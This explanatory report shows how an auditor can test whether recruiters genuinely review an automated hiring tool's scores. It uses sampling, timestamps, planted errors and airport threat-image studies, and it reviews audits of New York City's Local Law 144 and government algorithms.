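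To find out whether the rule worked throughout the six months, the auditor needs a sample from the whole period. She should draw it from the list of rejected applicants, not the file of written reasons, because a rejection without reasons would not appear in that file. Suppose the council rejected 1,200 people, and she picks 60 at random and finds a written reason for each. About 5% of all the rejections, or 60 people, could still lack reasons, because a sample of this size would include none of them almost one time in 20.

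All 60 forms could be complete even if the reviews were worthless, so she also has to test what the recruiters did before they filled in the forms.

### Tests that use existing records

The easiest test is whether the reasons were saved before the decision took effect. If a recruiter saved them at 10:04 and the email went out at 10:05, she did not invent them after a complaint. The auditor should rely on the server's clock rather than a date the recruiter typed, and should check earlier versions of the text, because a recruiter could save "see CV" in March and replace it with a full paragraph in May. Even reliable times show only that the reasons were saved before the email was sent. The recruiter may still have made up her mind when she saw the score and written her reasons afterwards.

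The auditor can also compare the time a file was open with the time it takes to read. At 238 words a minute, the speed used in the Utah warrant study, a 700-word CV takes about three minutes. But a recruiter who knows that the job requires a driving licence may need only ten seconds to see that an applicant has none, and a long time may only mean that the file was left open over lunch. Daily totals are stronger evidence. Two hundred such CVs contain 140,000 words, nearly ten hours of reading, so a recruiter who decided on all of them in a seven-hour day can't have read every one in full.

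Override rates are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge cases for themselves. Override rates are also easy to manipulate. If managers tell recruiters that auditors expect a rate of 5%, recruiters can override 5% of recommendations, whether or not those are the right ones to override.

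Repeated wording is another warning sign. If recruiters used the same 12 sentences for 300 rejections, they may have pasted them in without reading anything. But "no driving licence" is a good reason every time it is true. Counting repeated sentences also fails to catch a recruiter who asks a language model to phrase one empty reason in 300 different ways. The auditor will learn more by checking 50 reasons against the applicants' files to see whether each one is true and whether it adds anything to the machine-written rationale.

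### Deciding the case again

Somebody has to decide a case again to find out whether the rejection was right. The auditor could give a sample of applications to experienced recruiters from another council, without the software's scores or the original decisions. The sample should include applicants whose rejections the council's recruiters overrode, because otherwise the auditor can't detect mistaken overrides.

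Experienced recruiters often disagree, so a second opinion can't be treated as the correct answer. Suppose outside recruiters disagree with the council in 15% of cases. If two of them decide the same cases separately and disagree with each other in 12%, much of the 15% may be ordinary differences of opinion. If they almost never disagree with each other, the 15% points to a problem with the council's decisions.

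This test comes too late for the applicants unless the council reopens their cases. The EDPS similarly notes that any sampling may miss errors in the cases nobody selects. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

### Forty planted errors

An auditor who plants errors knows the right answer in advance. She could take old applications that a panel unanimously considered strong, change the names, attach low scores and add them to the recruiters' queue. The software removes each planted case once a recruiter has decided on it, so that no invented applicant takes an interview slot. She should also plant weak applications with deservedly low scores, to measure how often recruiters wrongly override a correct score.

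Suppose the recruiters miss 12 of 40 planted errors. They caught 28, so the observed hit rate is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%. Another 40 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is Wilson's 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the observed hit rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96:

centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

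The interval is centred on 68.2% with a margin of 13.7 percentage points, so it runs from about 55% to 82%. The council therefore can't tell whether its recruiters catch little more than half of such errors or about four in five. If recruiters caught the same share of 160 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

Judging one recruiter is much harder. If four recruiters each received ten planted errors and one caught seven, the confidence interval for her detection rate would run from 40% to 89%. It would be unfair to discipline or promote her on that evidence.

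The formula also assumes that the planted errors are independent tests. If 20 of the 40 involve the same foreign certificate, a recruiter who has never heard of it may miss all 20, so the interval is too narrow. The interval doesn't apply to kinds of mistakes the auditor didn't plant.

The share of planted errors matters too, because forty in a queue of 200 would soon make the recruiters suspicious of every low score. To keep the share to 3% with the same forty errors, the auditor would need a queue of about 1,300 applications.

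### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have much more experience with planted errors than employers do. Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags. At many airports, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to some of these images, typically 1% to 4%. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted.

Real bombs are so rare that screeners could easily stop noticing them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they were less willing to report a threat. They looked at fewer objects in each image too, so they were searching less thoroughly. Recruiters who almost never see a wrong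 score may likewise become less willing to report one and less thorough in checking for them.

Planted threats make targets more common and give screeners regular feedback, which might keep them attentive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes such a benefit in laboratory experiments. It also examines whether planted targets help people find targets that look different from the planted ones, and whether the benefit depends on feedback. The first question matters to the council because, if planting foreign certificates only makes recruiters look harder at certificates, they could become less likely to notice that the software has confused two employers.

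Evidence from airport baggage screeners suggests that attention depends heavily on workload. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of screeners at an international airport. Twenty-two inspected bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 stopped after 20 minutes. Hit rates stayed stable when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, screeners sped up and missed more threats. In a simulated task (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), performance did not fall over an hour, with or without breaks.

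An airport study described in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a Swiss security research centre's newsletter, found that the share of planted threats that screeners caught began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The researchers used the planted threats to measure performance, so their data can't show how attentive screeners would have been without them. For the council, the lesson is to plant errors in busy weeks as well as quiet ones.

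There is stronger evidence that planted threats measure performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on planted threats was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item.

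But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted threats. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of planted threats would find 90% of real ones. The council should treat its recruiters' 70% with the same caution.

Ranking individual screeners fairly takes many planted threats. When the average hit rate was below 90%, each screener needed about 100 planted threats for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory training. Over the whole study, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per screener in each six-month period. Screeners became harder to tell apart as their scores rose, possibly because they had learned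 to recognise the images.

A screener at this airport saw about 345 planted threats in six months. If planted errors made up 3% of a recruiter's cases, she would see only 18 in the 600 applications she handles in that time. The council can use planted errors to assess its recruitment team as a whole, but would need years of results to compare two recruiters reliably.

Planted threats can also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test of 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. In almost one image in six, the planted threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. These flaws had a small effect. Without them, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. An invented job application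 may be harder to disguise, since a recruiter can look up the applicant's previous employer.

The airport records did not include a usable false alarm rate, partly because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate the screeners' sensitivity. The council could calculate its recruiters' sensitivity by planting correct low scores too.

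### Four conditions for effective oversight

Planted errors can reveal that recruiters miss mistakes, but they don't explain why. For that, the auditor can use the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The EDPS puts much of the responsibility for meeting these conditions on organisations, not on individual reviewers. At the council, an auditor could look for this evidence:

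| Condition | Evidence the auditor could collect | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | She overrides a rejection in a test copy and checks that the applicant moves on to an interview | The software restores the rejection when it recalculates the scores |
| Relevant information | She asks recruiters to explain five recent rejections using only what their screen displays | Recruiters have to open another program to see the CV, and the logs show that few do |
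| Freedom to disagree | She interviews recruiters in private and compares the appraisals of those who override often with the rest | Managers demand an explanation for overrides but never for agreement |
| Fitting intentions | She reads performance targets and compares hit rates on planted errors before and after a target changes | Recruiters receive a bonus for the number of applications they close |

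From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could officially override it. According to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor could have discovered this by talking to the advisers, but would have learned little about it from a test copy of the software.

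Targets can be just as harmful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that people on benefits had reported and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking these notices, but the EDPS reports that investigations found many had processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

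Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first without being told to. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. A certificate from an ethics course would therefore be weak evidence that a reviewer has fitting intentions.

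### Missing documents under New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers looked for these documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

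The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers only employers that rely solely on the tool's output, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that published nothing may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may believe that its recruiters' judgment counts for more than the score. The paper calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation.

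A later search by Gerchick et al. (2025) also found few public bias audits. As of early November 2024, they knew of 44 public reports, which covered 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

The published audits may not be typical either. Nearly all of those in *Null Compliance* gave ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected people from a less successful group more than 80% as often as people from the most successful one. US employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers were publishing favourable audits and withholding the others, since an audit that revealed discrimination could attract lawsuits.

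These studies measure whether documents exist, not how recruiters use the scores, although an employer's exemption may depend on that use. A company might say that its recruiters give the score little weight when they actually reject everyone near the bottom of the list. The law should cover that company, but an investigator couldn't tell this from its website. To expose the false exemption, an auditor would need the company's rejection records or a test with planted errors.

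### A review that missed problems

The New York State Comptroller's office went further in a December 2025 audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to the city's complaints line and re-examined a set of companies the department had already reviewed.

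The test calls worked like planted errors, because the auditors knew where each complaint should have gone. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received few complaints from the public and had not investigated why.

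The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors tested that review by independently examining the same companies. They found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality and independence of the bias audits, their data and methods, and their publication. If all 17 were real and included the one the department had found, the department had caught about 6% of them. Nobody had confirmed that the 17 were violations, so the share it caught could be higher.

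Unlike the student investigators, the auditors found signs that a review had failed even though the documents were available. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but according to DLA Piper, it used neither when it judged possible violations. The finding concerns officials who check companies' paperwork, so it is only indirect evidence about recruiters who check software. It also covers only companies that had published an audit, so it can't show how many others should have published one.

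The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt write that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

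The department therefore depends on complaints, which is hard to defend after three-quarters of the test calls were misdirected. *Null Compliance* states that the law does not give the department proactive powers to investigate, but the comptroller's auditors concluded that it can enforce the law proactively and rarely does.

### Audits of governments' own systems

Government agencies also decide what to disclose about their own software. In a separate audit of New York City's AI governance, state auditors raised the issue that the city relies on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson said officials were reviewing the recommendations and that the city's March report had listed a record number of tools. The record number could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly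 or using more tools. An auditor could find out by comparing the reported tools with the software agencies have paid for.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements on matters such as privacy, security and control over the model. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks or unauthorised access. The findings don't show how often officials accepted a wrong recommendation.

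Canadian departments and US agencies first decide for themselves whether the rules apply to a system, so an auditor who counted Canada's published impact assessments or the waivers that US agencies must summarise in public would face the same difficulty as the student investigators in New York. Even if a complete record states that an official reviews every case, the auditor would have to decide a sample of those cases again to test the claim.
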